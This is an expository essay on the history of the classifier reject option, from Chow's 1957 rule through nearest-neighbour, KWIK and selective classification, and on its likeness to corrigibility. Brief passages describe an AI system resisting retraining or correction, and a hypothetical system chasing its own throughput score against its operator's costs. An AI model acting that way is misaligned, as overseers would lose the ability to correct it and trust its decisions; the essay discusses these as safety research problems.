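# The reject option from pattern recognition to AI safety: borrowing, rediscovery and missing citations

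## What a reject option is, and how borrowing can be told from rediscovery

A reject option lets a classifier give no answer on a case, at a known penalty. A classifier is a procedure that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a machine that reads postcodes takes a picture of an envelope, separates the digits and assigns each one to a class from 0 to 9. Some digits are smudged, broken or written so that a 4 could pass for a 9, and a machine that must always answer will send some of those letters to the wrong town. With a reject option, it passes the doubtful image to a clerk instead. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) reports that clerks at a single centre in Salt Lake City receive about 2.3 million address images a day.

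Engineers had put this idea into mathematical form by 1957. Since then, statisticians, medical researchers, learning theorists and AI safety researchers have all described machines that hand over decisions they should not make alone, but they have not always cited the engineers. Some may have borrowed the idea without saying so, some may have rediscovered it, and others may have been working on a different problem that only superficially resembles this one.

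### Errors, rejects and coverage

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a postcode reader that Le Cun, Boser and colleagues built at AT&T Bell Laboratories around 1990. They trained a neural network on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, along with 2,549 printed digits. They tested it on 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits that it had not seen in training. When it had to answer every time, its error rate, the share of all cases that get a wrong answer, was 3.4 percent. All the errors were on handwritten digits. To bring the error rate on handwritten digits down to 1 percent, the network had to leave 9 percent of them unanswered. That 9 percent is the reject rate, and the remaining 91 percent is the coverage, the share of cases the machine answers.

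By these figures, the network made about 92 errors without rejection and about 20 with it, so rejecting some 180 digits removed about 72 errors. The network would have read the other 110 or so rejected digits correctly, but a clerk would still have had to read them. Le Cun and colleagues chose their rejection thresholds by looking at results on the test digits, so the same improvement on new digits would probably have required more rejections.

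The theory behind such thresholds uses the posterior probability, which is the probability of a class given the input. Before the scan, all ten digits may be about equally likely. Afterwards, a particular scrawl might be a 4 with probability 0.55, a 9 with probability 0.43 and anything else with probability 0.02. The best guess is 4, which has a 45% chance of being wrong. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, is to reject whenever the highest posterior probability falls below a threshold that depends on how bad errors and rejections are. The Bell Laboratories network used a rougher test. It had ten output units, one per digit, and its answer was accepted only if the most active unit was above one threshold, the runner-up was below another, and the gap between them was wide enough.

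Any classifier can look accurate if it answers rarely enough, so an accuracy figure means little without the coverage, the share of cases answered. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to plot accuracy on the answered cases against the reject rate. Papers also differ in how they calculate error rates. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, counted errors as a share of all cases, while many of the machine-learning papers in the survey count them as a share of answered cases only. For the postcode reader the two methods give similar rates (20 errors in 2,007 digits, or 20 in about 1,826), but at a reject rate of 50 percent the second rate would be twice the first.

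### Ambiguity and novelty

A machine may decline for either of two different reasons. Ambiguity rejection means declining because the input fits two or more classes about equally well, as with the 4 that might be a 9. More training data may not help, because if people write some 4s and some 9s with the same strokes, the image lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include cases where the model is too simple for the task. For example, a model that separates two classes with a straight line when the true boundary curves will keep making mistakes near the bend, however much data it is trained on.

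Novelty rejection means declining to classify an input because it is unlike anything in the training data. For example, someone may write a letter B where a digit belongs, or the scanner may develop a fault. The posterior probability is a poor guide in these cases, because the probabilities of the ten digits add up to one whatever is on the envelope. The B may be classified as an 8 with high probability because it looks even less like the other nine digits. Catching it requires some estimate of how common such inputs were in training, which is separate from which digit fits best. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that most models that learn only to tell classes apart, including ordinary neural networks, contain no such estimate. A designer can add one as a filter in front of the classifier.

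A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Le Cun and colleagues showed several digits "quite unlike anything in the training set" that their network classified correctly. A strict novelty filter would have rejected all of them.

Chow's rule uses only posterior probabilities, so it handles ambiguity but not novelty. An author who wanted a machine to stop in unfamiliar surroundings had a problem that Chow's rule does not solve, and may have had no reason to cite it.

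### Corrigibility

The closest concept to the reject option in AI safety is corrigibility, an AI system's cooperation with attempts to correct it or shut it down, despite incentives to resist. The term comes from a paper by researchers at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) includes the abstract. The incentives to resist are what make corrigibility difficult. Most goals are better achieved by a system that keeps pursuing them, as Hudson (2025) explains, so a system with a half-learned goal often has an incentive to avoid the training that would change it. The off-switch game, a model of a machine under human supervision, shows the similarity to a reject option most clearly. In the version in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (February 2026), the assistant can act, switch itself off,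 or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. Waiting corresponds to passing the digit to the clerk, because in both cases a machine that could have gone ahead leaves the decision to a human.

### Who took up the idea, and when

The dates below mark known work in each field, and earlier examples may exist.

- Character recognition, 1957. Chow (1957) described a recognition system that makes the error rate as low as possible for a given reject rate.
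- Statistics, 1970 and after. Hellman (1970), in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, treated the case in which the designer has only labelled examples and does not know the underlying probabilities. By 2006 the subject had reached *The Canadian Journal of Statistics*.
- Learning theory, 2008 to 2010. KWIK learning (short for "knows what it knows") appeared in 2008 and requires a learner to be accurate or say "I don't know". Work on the trade-off between coverage and accuracy followed by 2010.
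- Medicine, by 2009. Hendrickx and colleagues cite work of that year on diagnosis, a field where a wrong answer can do serious harm.
- AI safety, 2014. The paper on corrigibility appeared in October of that year.
- Language models, the 2020s. Researchers began to test whether systems that generate text decline, or ask, when they lack an answer.

Authors who cite a founding reference usually choose a later paper by the same engineer, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and reject probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues also date the field to 1970, although their list of works on ambiguity begins with one from 1958. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still lists the 1957 paper first among its references.

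Engineers were actively developing reading machines during the thirteen years between Chow's two papers. *Automatic Character Recognition*, a US government survey published by the National Bureau of Standards in May 1961, describes reject thresholds high enough to screen out characters that a machine would probably misread. Several readers then under development displayed the unread characters so that a person could type them in. The survey also tabulates break-even reject rates, estimating that a reader costing $100,000 could replace ten keypunch operators and still save money if it rejected no more than 20 percent of documents. A history that starts in 1970 omits this work and can wrongly suggest that later engineers could have learned the idea only from Chow's 1970 paper.

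### Four signs of influence

To tell whether an idea was borrowed or rediscovered, historians can look for citations, shared authors or acquaintances, shared terms and shared mathematics. Hellman and Raviv's paper has all four, so it is a useful standard for judging doubtful cases.

They credit the optimal rejection rule to Chow, under a single reference number that covers both the 1957 and the 1970 papers. A citation like this is good evidence that the authors knew of the earlier work by the time they finished, but weaker evidence that they got the idea there, since a reference can be added late, at a referee's request, or copied from someone else's list. A missing citation is even weaker evidence of rediscovery. Le Cun and colleagues list eleven references, none by Chow, yet they measured a reject rate at a fixed error rate on the kind of task Chow had analysed. This doesn't show that they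 invented rejection afresh, because reading machines had worked this way for decades and engineers seldom cite a source for ordinary practice.

Contact between people shows that they had an opportunity to borrow. Raviv worked at IBM's Watson Research Center, as Hellman had earlier, and Chow's second paper was issued as an IBM research report as well as a journal article. Hellman and Raviv submitted their manuscript in September 1969, four months before the journal printed Chow's article. They may well have read the report at IBM, though they could also have added the reference when they revised the manuscript that December. If they had not cited Chow's paper, the shared employer would prove only that they had ample opportunity to hear of the work. Finding no contact strengthens the case for independence only a little, because people also learn ideas from lectures, textbooks and machines on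 the market.

Searching for shared vocabulary can miss related work and turn up unrelated work. Hellman and Raviv remark that communication theorists call rejections "erasures", so a search for "reject" would miss a whole neighbouring literature on the same operation. Novelty rejection is also called outlier rejection or distance rejection. Conversely, "rejection sampling" is a way of drawing random examples from a distribution and is unrelated to handing cases to a clerk. A shared word is some evidence of borrowing when it is unusual, but "reject" is common in factories, and two groups could easily adopt it independently.

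Shared mathematics is often not the strongest evidence of borrowing, because two authors working on the same problem may derive the same result independently. Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of one unit and a rejection a penalty of a fifth of a unit. Anyone can then work out in a line or two that the machine should reject when its chance of being wrong exceeds one fifth. Choices that the problem does not force are better evidence, such as an odd notation, the same worked example or, above all, the same mistake. Hellman and Raviv found that a bound published by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi can fail when one class produces observations that the other never does. Repeating Rényi's mistake in a later paper would be evidence of borrowing in a way that a correct formula could not be.

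### Debt, rediscovery or resemblance

An unacknowledged debt exists when authors took an idea from earlier work and did not say so. To establish one, a historian needs positive evidence of contact, such as a shared colleague, an unusual term or an error repeated from the earlier work. Similarity and a missing citation are not enough. Independent rediscovery means reaching an earlier result without having drawn on it. The evidence for this is mostly negative, so a single letter or lecture note could overturn the verdict. Two papers may also resemble each other because both draw on a third source. For example, the title of Chow's 1957 paper includes "decision functions", a term from statistical decision theory, and anyone else who started from that theory could have arrived at a similar rule without having heard of Chow.

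All of this assumes that the two papers address the same problem, which is far from obvious for corrigibility. In Nayebi's design, the assistant's best policy is to wait for the human whenever waiting is possible. In pattern recognition terms that is a reject rate of 100 percent, which would make a postcode reader useless. A clerk also supplies the digit that the machine could not read, while the human in Nayebi's game only lets an action proceed or stops it. And because a digit classifier has no incentive to keep the clerk away from the envelope, Chow's theory contains no result about removing such an incentive for a safety paper to cite. The two problems do share the question of when a machine in doubt should stop and let someone else decide. Pattern recognition studied that question long ago, so if a safety paper takes it up without citing the older work, the omission needs explaining.

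## Theory from pattern recognition: when rejecting costs less than guessing

Chow wrote his 1957 paper at the Burroughs Corporation, an American maker of office machines. The task was to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, but worn print and electrical noise distorted it. One approach was to score the signal against every character and accept the best match, but reject the signal if the runner-up's score came within a fixed fraction of the best match's. Chow looked for the best possible rule and found that this one fell short of it for both kinds of noise he analysed. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the paper and its 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

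### Three costs and one threshold

Suppose that the machine knows the posterior probability of each class, and that the highest of them is p. If it answers with that class, it will be right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of answering is therefore

p × (correct cost) + (1 − p) × (error cost).

Any other answer would be wrong more often and would cost more. Rejecting costs the same whatever the character turns out to be. So the machine should reject when the reject cost is lower than the expected cost of answering, and rearranging that inequality gives Chow's rule: reject when

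p < (error cost − reject cost) / (error cost − correct cost).

For example, suppose a letter costs 1 cent if the machine reads it correctly, 5 cents if a clerk has to read it, and 21 cents if it goes to the wrong town. The threshold is (21 − 5) / (21 − 1), or 0.8. A scrawl that is a 4 with probability 0.55 should go to the clerk, because answering "4" would cost 10 cents on average, compared with 5 cents for the clerk. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the differences between the costs, so adding a cent to all three or doubling all three doesn't change it.

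The reject option isn't always worth having. With two classes, the higher posterior is never below one half, so if the clerk cost more than 11 cents, the machine should always guess. If the clerk cost no more than a correct machine reading, the machine should send the clerk everything it was not certain about.

### The 1957 paper

Chow's 1957 treatment was more general than this formula. He gave every kind of misreading its own loss, because registering a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than registering it as a 9. The machine calculates the expected loss for each possible answer and for rejecting, and chooses the option with the lowest. When the losses differ, the best answer may not be the most probable one. Suppose a character is a 9 with probability 0.55 and a 4 with probability 0.45. Writing 9 for a true 4 has a loss of 10, the reverse mistake has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a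 loss of 3. The expected loss is 4.5 for answering "9" and 0.55 for answering "4", so the machine should answer "4". The rule reduces to a single threshold on the highest posterior when the loss is the same for all errors, the same for all rejections and the same for all correct readings.

Some designers can't quantify how bad an error is but know how many rejects their clerks can handle. Chow proved that the same kind of threshold gives them the lowest possible error rate for a given reject rate. The proof compares the threshold rule with any rival rule that rejects equally often. We can assume the rival chooses the most probable class whenever it answers, since no other choice would lower its error rate. The two rules then differ only in which cases they reject. Where they differ, the rival answers cases whose highest posterior is below the threshold and rejects an equal share of cases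 above it. Swapping the two groups can't reduce the number of correct answers, so no rival has a lower error rate.

The paper also describes an error-free machine, which answers only when exactly one character could have produced the signal. This is close to the agreement rule that learning theorists later studied, although Chow defined it by the possible noise rather than by a set of hypotheses. It works only if the noise has a limit, because if any character could produce any signal, however rarely, the machine would reject everything.

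Chow took the framework of costs and decision rules from Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), and he cited work by David Van Meter and David Middleton, who had already applied decision theory to detecting signals in noise. Within two years, the journal *Matematika* printed a Russian translation of his paper, Chow (1959), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*. Practitioners were slower to adopt the theory. Agrawala remarked in 1977 that the early work on optical character recognition had relied on ad hoc techniques and made no use of it. The postcode reader that Le Cun and colleagues built around 1990 still compared its best score with the runner-up's, much as the machines of the 1950s could.

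### Two overlapping classes

In a simple example, a machine must tell apart two equally common classes by a single measurement, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A measurement of v belongs to the class with mean +1 with posterior probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)). With a rejection threshold of 0.8 on the higher posterior, the machine should reject measurements within 0.69 of zero. With a threshold of 0.9, it should reject those within 1.10 of zero.

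| Lowest posterior answered | Reject rate | Error rate | Errors among answered cases | Rejects per error avoided, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no rejection) | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 90.2% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 100 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the machine rejects 334 cases in every 1,000 and avoids about 114 errors. It would have classified the other 220 correctly. Raising the threshold to 0.9 adds 187 rejects but avoids only 27 more errors, or about seven more rejects per error avoided. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 36 rejects per error avoided.

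The number of rejects needed to avoid one error rises as the machine rejects more cases, because it rejects the most uncertain ones first. Where the classes are equally likely, half of the guesses would have been wrong, so avoiding one error takes two rejects on average. Where the more likely class has a posterior of 0.9, one guess in ten would have been wrong, so avoiding one error takes ten.

Past some point, then, rejecting more cases costs more than the errors it prevents. With the postal costs above, a machine that always answered would cost 4.17 cents per case. A threshold of 0.8 would lower the cost to 3.24 cents, but at 0.9 it would rise to 3.44 cents, even though the machine would make fewer than half as many errors.

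### The 1970 paper: errors from rejects alone

Chow's second paper, which he wrote at IBM, is about the whole curve of error rate against reject rate. He described the rule by a number t, the highest chance of error at which the machine still answers, so a posterior threshold of 0.8 gives t = 0.2. In terms of the three costs, t = (reject cost − correct cost) / (error cost − correct cost), which is one minus the 1957 threshold.

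If the error rate is plotted against the reject rate, the slope at any point is −t. The curve is steep at first and flattens as the machine rejects more cases, so each additional rejection prevents fewer errors. Chow also showed that the error rate among answered cases is at most t. In the example it is 6.8 percent when t is 20 percent, because most answered cases are much clearer than the least clear one the machine accepts.

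A more surprising result is that the reject rates alone determine the error rate. Write R(u) for the reject rate when the machine accepts a chance of error up to u. Then the error rate is

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ u dR(u).

The minus sign is there because R falls as u rises. A machine that starts by rejecting every uncertain case answers more of them as u increases. The cases it begins to answer as u passes 0.15 have a 15 percent chance of error, so 15 percent of them become errors. Adding up the errors from each small increase in u gives the total. The table allows a rough check. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 lets the machine answer another 18.7 percent of all cases, each with a 10 to 20 percent chance of error. That should add between 1.9 and 3.7 percentage points of errors, and the actual increase is 2.7.

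Chow saw that this could make a reading machine's error rate easier to measure. People generally have to inspect the characters to find the machine's errors, but the machine can count its own rejects. An engineer could therefore run unlabelled documents through the machine at a series of thresholds, record the reject rates and calculate the error rate from them.

The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If a machine assigns a posterior of 0.95 to cases that it gets right 80 percent of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 5 percent for them instead of 20, so an overconfident machine appears more accurate than it is. Chow suggested also measuring the real curve, which was laborious and, unlike the calculation, required labels, and comparing the two curves to see whether the assumed distributions fit.

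The curve need not be smooth. In another of Chow's examples, 37.5 percent of all cases fall in a region where the two classes overlap, and every case there has the same one-in-three chance of error. The machine can answer all of these cases and make errors on 12.5 percent of its total input, or reject them all and make none. To get an error rate in between, it has to reject some of them at random.

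The curve may offer no acceptable point. Suppose the penalty for an error is 1,000 times the penalty for a rejection, and a correct answer has no penalty. The threshold is then 0.999, and in the example with two normal distributions the machine would reject 99.3 percent of cases. More information helps far more than adjusting the threshold. Averaging four independent measurements would cut the reject rate to 39 percent at the same threshold, and from 33 percent to 4 percent at a threshold of 0.8. Hellman and Raviv proved a general version of this. The reject rate is at most the error rate without rejection divided by t, since every rejected case had at least a chance t of being an error. With repeated independent measurements, the reject rate shrinks exponentially.

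### Estimated probabilities

Designers rarely know the probabilities the rule requires, and Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic noise statistics were hard to obtain. Hellman's nearest-neighbour rule of 1970 uses labelled examples instead. The machine finds the k training examples most similar to the new input and answers only if at least k′ belong to the same class. Hellman bounded the rule's error rate in terms of the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve.

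*Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) explains that the share of neighbours in a class estimates its posterior probability, but reliably only when both k and the training set are very large. Requiring four matching votes from five neighbours looks like setting a threshold of 0.8. But if an input has a true posterior of 0.7, and training examples are so dense around it that its neighbours amount to random draws, at least four of the five will agree about 56 percent of the time. The machine will then answer more than half of such cases, while Chow's rule would reject them all at that threshold. Dalitz also notes that Hellman gave no method for choosing the required number of votes.

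*The Nearest Neighbor and the Bayes Error Rates* (Loizou and Maybank, 1987) compares the neighbour rule with Chow's at equal coverage and with unlimited training data. It shows that the neighbour rule's error rate is at most a certain multiple of the optimal one. The multiple depends on the number of neighbours, the number of votes required and the number of classes. Because the result assumes unlimited data, it gives less assurance about a particular machine trained on a few thousand digits.

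Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated posteriors contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. If a classifier overstates its confidence by 0.1 whenever it answers "4" and understates it by 0.1 whenever it answers "9", a single threshold of 0.8 will accept some 4s that have a 30 percent chance of being wrong and reject some 9s that have an 85 percent chance of being right. Thresholds of 0.9 for the 4s and 0.7 for the 9s would correct both errors.

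Fumera and colleagues chose the per-class thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on answered cases without exceeding a set reject rate, and reported an advantage for their rule on remote-sensing images that combined data from several sensors. Separate thresholds can't do worse than a single one in principle, because the designer could set them all equal. But the designer has to estimate each one from data, and a rare class may have too few examples to estimate its threshold well. One threshold per class also can't correct a classifier that is overconfident about some members of a class and underconfident about others.

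### Inputs from outside the known classes

Even carefully estimated posteriors can't show that an input belongs to none of the classes. In the example with two normal distributions, a measurement of 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean and almost certainly comes from a broken instrument or a third kind of object. Yet its posterior probability for the first class is above 0.99999999, so Chow's rule accepts it with more confidence than nearly any genuine case.

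Dalitz explains that adding a class called "unknown" fails because the designer has no representative sample of the unknown and so can't estimate its distribution. Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson proposed a different test in 1993, which they called distance rejection. In its simplest form, the machine measures the average distance from the new input to its k nearest training examples and rejects the input if that distance is too large. In the two-class example, a machine could reject any measurement above 4 or below −4, which is more than three standard deviations outside the two means. It would then reject the measurement of 10 but only about 0.13 percent of the ordinary cases.

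It is hard to choose the distance beyond which an input should be rejected. Chow's threshold follows from the costs, but a distance threshold does so only if someone also knows how often strange inputs will arrive and what they will look like. Distances also mean different things in crowded and sparse regions, so David Tax and Robert Duin tried dividing the distance to the nearest training example by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour. According to Dalitz, this measure failed to detect outliers in their first experiments and later succeeded only on one data set with very few training examples. On two historic prints, Dalitz's own method was good at finding broken or touching characters but less reliable at recognising specks of noise.

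Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate novelty filter works with any classifier, including one already in use, and saves computation because the classifier never processes the rejected inputs. But the filter uses no information about where the classifier makes mistakes, so it can't replace Chow's threshold.

### Training with a price on rejection

All of these methods first build a classifier and then decide when to ignore it. In 2006, statisticians began to include the penalty for rejecting in training itself. Radu Herbei and Marten Wegkamp studied classifiers with a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and a fixed amount d for a rejection. These are Chow's penalties, applied to a finite set of examples instead of known probabilities. The resulting loss is hard to train on because it changes in jumps. A small change to the classifier usually changes none of its answers,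 so the loss stays the same and gives the training algorithm no sign of whether the change was in the right direction.

Peter Bartlett and Wegkamp replaced the jumps in the loss with sloping lines in 2008. Their classifier gives each input a score that is positive for one class, negative for the other, and near zero for a rejection. Let m be the score if the true class is the positive one, and minus the score otherwise. The loss is zero when m is at least 1, and 1 − m when m is between 0 and 1. When m is negative, the loss is 1 − am, where a is (1 − d) / d and d is the reject cost. If d is 0.2, a is 4, so the loss is four times as steep when m is negative as when m is between 0 and 1.

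The slope a has the value needed to reproduce Chow's rule. If the positive class has posterior probability p, raising the score from 0 towards 1 reduces the loss at a rate of 1 with probability p and increases it at a rate of a with probability 1 − p. This lowers the expected loss only if p > a(1 − p), which is equivalent to p > 1 − d. With a reject cost of 0.2, the best score is therefore zero until one class reaches a posterior of 0.8. The algorithm rejects the right inputs without estimating the posterior, if the classifier is flexible enough to give each input its best score.

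Many classifiers are not that flexible. For example, a classifier that separates 1s from 7s with a straight line may use distance from the line as its measure of confidence. If a faulty scanner produces a cluster of unreadable images far from the line, no threshold on that score will reject the cluster while keeping the clear digits closer in. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, avoided this problem by learning two functions, one to classify and one to reject. They derived sloping losses for the pair and proved bounds on its performance on new data. The bounds depend on how complex both functions are allowed to be. *Optimal Rejection Function Meets Character Recognition Tasks* applied the method to character recognition, where Chow had started. It used features from one layer of a neural network to classify characters and features from another to reject them, and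 the combination did better than traditional rejection strategies.

A designer who does not want to set a reject cost can fix a target instead. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc and colleagues (2023) compared three versions of the problem: minimise total cost, answer as many cases as possible while keeping the risk on answered cases below a limit, or minimise that risk while answering at least a given share. They proved that all three lead to the same strategy. The machine makes the best available prediction, accepts it if its expected loss is low enough, and chooses at random whether to accept it if the case is exactly on the boundary. The random choice is sometimes necessary, as in Chow's overlapping region, where every case was equally doubtful.

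Much of this was already in Chow's 1957 paper, at least for known probabilities and equal error costs. Chow minimised the error rate at a fixed reject rate, which is almost the third version, and showed which costs would give the same machine. Even specialists who know his name can lose track of what he did first. Franc and colleagues present the third version as their own definition and credit the cost-based version to Chow's 1970 paper instead of the 1957 one. Their proof is more general than his, though, and their algorithms learn the necessary uncertainty scores from examples.

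### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's proofs require exact probabilities. The later methods use examples instead, which helps only if the examples come from the same source as the cases the machine will face. If a machine is trained to read one country's handwriting, a rejection threshold that suits that handwriting may work badly on another country's.

The reject cost is also a fixed number, which assumes that a clerk always takes the same time and never makes a mistake. If an error costs 5 units and a clerk costs 1, the threshold is 0.8. If the clerk misreads a tenth of the rejected images, the true cost of a rejection is 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.7. Smudges that are hard for the machine are probably hard for clerks too, so the cost should vary from image to image. In medicine, it also depends on which doctor receives the case. The cost can vary with workload as well, since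 the five-hundredth reject in an hour may cost far more than the first if it delays all the others.

Chow also assumes that the machine's decisions don't affect its later inputs, which allows him to minimise the cost of each case separately. This is reasonable for mail, since rejecting one envelope doesn't change the handwriting on the next. It is less reasonable for cheques if a forger can learn which alterations get through, and it is false for a machine whose actions determine the situations it meets next. For such a machine, the cost of an error includes all its later consequences, so it can't be set in advance as one of three fixed costs.

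Finally, the machine has no stake in the outcome. The designer sets the costs, and the circuit compares a few voltages and selects the smallest or largest. Suppose instead that a developer trained a system to maximise the number of letters it processed. Every rejection would lower its score, so it would tend to answer cases that the post office would rather send to a clerk. Chow's formula would still give the right threshold for the costs the system acted on, but these would no longer be the post office's costs.

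## Learning theory: answering only when all surviving hypotheses agree

Learning theorists found a way to decide when a machine should answer without the class probabilities that Chow's rule requires. The designer lists the hypotheses, which are all the formulas that might correctly sort inputs into classes, and the machine discards any that misclassify a labelled example. It answers a new input only if all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If the list includes the correct hypothesis and the examples are labelled correctly, that hypothesis always survives, so a unanimous answer must be right.

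Researchers published versions of this agreement rule in 1988, 2008, 2010 and 2016, each time under a different name.

### Eight hypotheses and seven questions

Suppose a machine sorts parcels marked with letters from A to H, and parcels with one of these letters need a customs check. The machine starts with eight hypotheses, one for each letter that might require the check. When a parcel marked A arrives, hypothesis A implies a check and the other seven imply none, so the machine outputs "I don't know" and a clerk supplies the right answer. If the parcel needs a check, only hypothesis A survives. If it doesn't, the machine eliminates hypothesis A and keeps the other seven.

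The machine asks only when two surviving hypotheses disagree, so each right answer removes at least one. In the worst case, each answer removes only one. If parcels A to G all turn out to need no check, only H is left after seven questions, and the machine never needs an eighth. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proved in *Knows What It Knows* that with any finite list of hypotheses and noise-free answers, the number of "I don't know" outputs is at most one less than the number of hypotheses.

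The machine may need fewer questions. If the inputs were crates holding parcels with four different letters, each answer could halve the list, and three answers would be enough. But the machine doesn't control what arrives, so three answers aren't guaranteed to be enough.

A good list of hypotheses can also save a lot of memorising. In an example by Li and colleagues, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised the outcome for each might have to see them all. But there are only 90 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so an owner using the agreement rule needs to be told the outcome at most 89 times.

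### Which promises survive a change of inputs

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) defines two requirements for a learner that can answer "I don't know". A learner is reliable if its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. It is "probably almost always useful" if, with high probability, it outputs "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs. The second requirement is needed because a program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable.

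Their example was the definition of a dependent in income tax law. A teacher breaks the definition into simpler concepts, such as "my child or my parent", and gives labelled examples of each in turn. The resulting program might be unable to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives had all died, but it would output "I don't know" rather than misclassify her. It keeps a separate list of hypotheses for each simpler concept, so it can identify which concept caused the uncertainty and request more examples of it.

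The program's answers are reliable if the correct hypothesis is on the list and the training examples are labelled correctly. For the program to answer often enough to be useful, new cases must also come from the same source as the training examples, because a different source might produce only cases on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. A change in the inputs can therefore make the program answer less often without causing more mistakes, whereas under Chow's rule it can also increase the error rate.

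Li and colleagues introduced KWIK learning, which limits the number of "I don't know" outputs even when an adversary picks every input. The limit is possible because the learner receives an answer each time it abstains, so it keeps learning while in use. The learner must also be accurate to within a set margin whenever it answers. Chow's analysis did not cover agents that learn by acting, but Li and colleagues wanted a guarantee of this kind for them because an agent's own choices determine what it sees next.

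In one example from the KWIK paper, an agent repeatedly crosses a small map and looks for the route with the lowest cost. The top route costs 12 and the middle route 13. After one trip along the middle, an agent that fitted a simple formula to its data would estimate 14 for the top route and would keep taking the middle one forever. A KWIK learner works out which costs are the same under every formula that fits the data. The data don't determine the cost of one section of the top route, so the learner answers "I don't know" for that section. The agent provisionally assumes that the section costs zero, tries the top route and finds that its total cost is lower. AI safety researchers later used "I don't know" in nearly the opposite way, as a reason to stop and ask rather than to explore.

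"I don't know" also has a narrower meaning in KWIK than Chow's rejection. Suppose a KWIK learner must estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1, with at most a 5 percent chance of failure. By Li and colleagues' bound, it outputs "I don't know" for the first 185 tosses. After that it reports a probability, perhaps 0.5, and never abstains again, although it still can't predict the next toss. Similarly, once a KWIK learner had established that a certain scrawl is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, it would count the scrawl as known, whereas a machine using Chow's rule would keep sending it to the clerk. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) draws a similar distinction between KWIK, where abstaining is a short-term measure, and its own setting, where learners may have to keep abstaining to avoid mistakes.

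Unlike Chow's rule, the agreement rule assigns no penalty to asking. The machine asks even when an error would be trivial and the one surviving hypothesis that disagrees with the others has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

### The cost of never being wrong

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied how much such a machine can answer. They called classification with a reject option "selective classification" and used "perfect learning" for the extreme case in which the error rate on answered cases must be zero. They proved that no strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases than the agreement rule. A strategy that answers an input on which two surviving hypotheses disagree will sometimes be wrong, because either hypothesis could be the true one.

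They also proved a minimum coverage for finite lists. With m random training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

1 − (0.69 × number of hypotheses + ln(1/δ)) / m.

(If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs replaces the number of hypotheses.) With eight hypotheses, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the machine will answer at least 91.5 percent of new cases from the same source, rising to at least 99.1 percent with 1,000 examples.

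Longer lists require many more examples under the agreement rule. Its bound contains the number of hypotheses, while the standard bound for a learner that always answers contains only the logarithm of that number. For 1,000 hypotheses, the standard bound guarantees an error rate below 10 percent after about 100 examples, but the agreement rule's bound requires about 7,000 to guarantee an "I don't know" rate below 10 percent. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that no better proof could remove this gap in general, because coverage really is that low for some lists and some sources of inputs.

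With infinitely many hypotheses, the machine may never be able to answer. Suppose the hypotheses are all the straight lines that could separate two classes, and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. After any finite number of examples, the region where all the surviving lines agree touches each arc only at isolated points. A new input almost certainly falls elsewhere, so coverage is zero. But El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that when inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, coverage approaches 100 percent as examples accumulate. They also found a quick way to apply the rule without listing the lines. The machine adds the new input to its training examples, once with each label, and abstains if a line can still separate the classes both times.

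Researchers had already mostly abandoned Rivest and Sloan's model by the early 1990s, according to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019), because Jyrki Kivinen had proved that even simple concepts such as rectangles could require an exponential number of examples. Hopkins and colleagues calculated how many labelled examples the model needs to learn flat boundaries when inputs are spread evenly through a ball. In nine dimensions, cutting the "I don't know" rate from 10 percent to 1 percent takes roughly 100,000 times as many. They found that the problem becomes manageable if the learner can also query which of two inputs lies further towards the positive side of the boundary.

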